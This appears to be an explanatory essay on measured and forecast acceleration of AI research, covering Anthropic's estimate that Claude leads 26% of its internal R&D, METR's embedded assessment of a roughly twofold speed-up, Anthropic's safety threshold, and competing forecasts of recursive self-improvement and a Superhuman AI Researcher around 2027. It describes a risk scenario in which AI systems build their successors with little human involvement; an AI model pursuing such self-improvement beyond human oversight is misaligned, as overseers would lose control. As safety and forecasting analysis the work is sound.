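This gain applies only to the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn combined it with the effect Cunningham and colleagues had already counted, and found that progress would sustain itself if γ, the return to researcher quality, were above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated γ at between 0.15 and 0.3, so the condition holds for about 60% of that range.

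That result assumes that the earlier estimates do not already include experimental taste. If they do, the result counts it twice. It also assumes a fully automated laboratory, in which AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range for γ, and it fails altogether once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

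Jaffe and Sherburn call both results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The warning matters because the second model assumes full automation, and a laboratory that needs no human researchers is close to what Clark predicts for 2027. The model therefore describes what might happen after his forecast came true, and gives little reason to think that it will. Similarly, TasteVal mainly affects the first model by changing the pace of progress after AI has automated coding.

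### How much of the research AI already does

Data from AI companies can cover steps that TasteVal leaves out. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

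According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic used a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" refers to the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no measured area in which it was fully autonomous.

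To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned each task a level.

Claude supplied both the description and the grade. It might mistake a large amount of AI activity for leadership, or miss decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down. A consistent error would distort the 26% figure more than the increase since February, and a rise from under 1% in six months is hard to explain by grading alone. But the index does not show whether AI leads the work that matters most. The quarter of the work that AI leads under supervision could be mostly routine, while people still make the few decisions that determine whether a new model succeeds.

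METR staff also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, according to Globaia, although researchers described "signs of life". AI sped up the work mainly by helping people. This is the most direct evidence of Anthropic's progress as of the autumn, and by that account the company had not reached recursive self-improvement (RSI).

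### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens for the work.

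METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

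Acceleration can have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, but thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

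METR's evidence complements TasteVal's because it comes from real model development at Anthropic, which includes all the steps that the benchmark omits, such as choosing the problems, running large training jobs and judging the results. The company as a whole got faster, but human researchers took part throughout the process that METR measured. TasteVal tests only one step with no human researcher involved. RSI would require the whole process to work without human researchers, and neither source tested that.

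METR measured Anthropic's progress largely on tasks with clear answers. If models are improving more slowly on work that is hard to score, METR's estimate could be right for tasks with clear answers but too high for the abilities a system would need to build its successor.

Outsiders cannot check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which findings depended on hidden material, so the redactions are unlikely to hide a direct contradiction. But METR also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its reasons for attributing most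 of the acceleration to AI are among the redactions, so the 80% estimate, on which the later forecasts depend, is the hardest figure for outsiders to judge.

To double overall progress, AI would have to speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and wrote in a personal capacity.

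Cotra starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power grows at its old pace, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. She takes a range of two to three times. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so labour has to speed up by the square of the target:

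*2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times*

Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, but she stresses that it is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at around twelve. This gives her figure only modest support, because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

In her simple model, if AI planned experiments well enough to make each chip-hour twice as productive, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take 4.5 times as much labour instead of nine times as much. METR's estimate does not show how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from this kind of experimental taste and how much came from faster coding.

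### Anthropic's safety threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's automation of that research is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section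 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Brinsa is right that the public wording hid how close the estimate was. A reader of "not yet" would hardly guess 1.97.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since expecting a twofold acceleration is enough. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it does not independently confirm METR's estimate.

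The threshold is also about speed, not autonomy. The company could meet it with a person in charge of every project, so meeting it would not count as RSI under Anthropic's definition.

### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

On the same day as the amended filing, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened them only slightly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

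METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues used. Kokotajlo's August settings had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The project then estimated a date for SAR in several ways.

| Method | Predicted arrival of SAR |
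|---|---|
| Extending research taste in a straight line at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending AI's self-reported boost to researchers' labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
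| Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

TasteVal does not appear in this list, although one of the methods extrapolates research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn put a measurement of taste into the AI Futures Model, which then forecast faster progress. Lifland and colleagues instead filtered the model's runs to match METR's speed-up, so their level of taste is inferred rather than measured. In the matching runs, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

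Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are less independent than they appear in the table. METR's assessment, the automation levels and some of the reports of faster work all come from inside Anthropic. If the company's figures overstate the acceleration, several of the estimates will be too early for the same reason.

The February date deserves the most caution. It depends on runs that had been very unlikely under the model, and these may be fast because of odd combinations of settings. When the project also required the runs to match a smaller AI effect of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but found no firm answer, so they could not be sure that filtering had fixed it. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would overturn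 the main conclusion.

The project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025, its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Such a large change within a year may be a reasonable response to new evidence, but it makes the forecast weak support for a particular year.

### Reasons to expect a later date

Zvi Mowshowitz shares the AI Futures Project's alarm but thinks it has gone somewhat too far about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. His reason for caution was that when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate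 of acceleration can move the predicted date a long way.

There are also doubts about the acceleration itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos brought one sudden jump and the underlying pace had not changed. He thinks that argument no longer holds once unreleased models are included, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The case for a steady acceleration therefore depends partly on a few recent models that the public cannot use.

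Before METR's report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is far higher, but METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3. If 1.3 were right and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. Most of the new forecasts for 2027 would then lose their main support.

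Past accelerations also had causes that were not self-reinforcing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while even if AI did not do the research. METR thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, so a similar explanation could account for at least part of the recent rise.

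In the spring, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He also suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain one striking result. METR has since ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. In November, Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly that research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The projection assumes the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. People usually automate the easy parts first, so progress could slow well before the automated share reaches 100%.

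The biggest uncertainty may be how a shortage of computing power would affect self-improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, written in mid-2026 by the blogger Scott Alexander, says nobody knows how AI progresses when a laboratory has far more talent than chips. Self-improvement could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". TasteVal bears on this question but does not settle it, because models' efficiency with a fixed supply of chips is rising fast while their final results improve much more slowly.

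### The same year for different events

Several people and organisations now mention 2027, but they are predicting different things.

| Source | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, October | "Full RSI" becomes possible | 2027 "more likely" |
| Anthropic's safety threshold | Progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic said in November that it had met it |
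| Lifland and colleagues, November | Companies would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027, without a substantial slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November | The same AI researcher as in the project's forecast | Below 50% in 2027 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, October | Superintelligence | Median of late 2028, as an extrapolation and not a forecast |

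SAR is the closest of these to what Clark forecasts, but either could come first. Clark requires a system that can build its successor. A system might do this slowly and expensively, mostly through routine engineering, and still do worse research than the best people. It would satisfy Clark's forecast without being a SAR. Clark argued in May that this route was possible.

The opposite could also happen. AI systems might outperform the best human research team while a company still needed employees to run its data centres, obtain training data or decide what the new model should do. By definition, a SAR lets a company do without human researchers, but not necessarily without other staff. Whether that counts as RSI depends on how strictly one reads "without human involvement". Mowshowitz expects the gap between SAR and RSI to be short in any case, because a company with a SAR could use it to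 build better AI.

The forecasts also differ in that Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while Clark stated no such condition in October. If laboratories agreed to such a slowdown and 2027 passed without either predicted event, Lifland and colleagues could say that their condition had not been met, but Clark's forecast would have been wrong.

The forecasts of 2027 are also less independent than they look. Much of the evidence that moved the AI Futures Project to that year, a month after Clark published his new date on 12 October, came from Anthropic, which he co-founded. METR's staff were still working inside Anthropic when he published, but nothing shows that he relied on the data they were examining.
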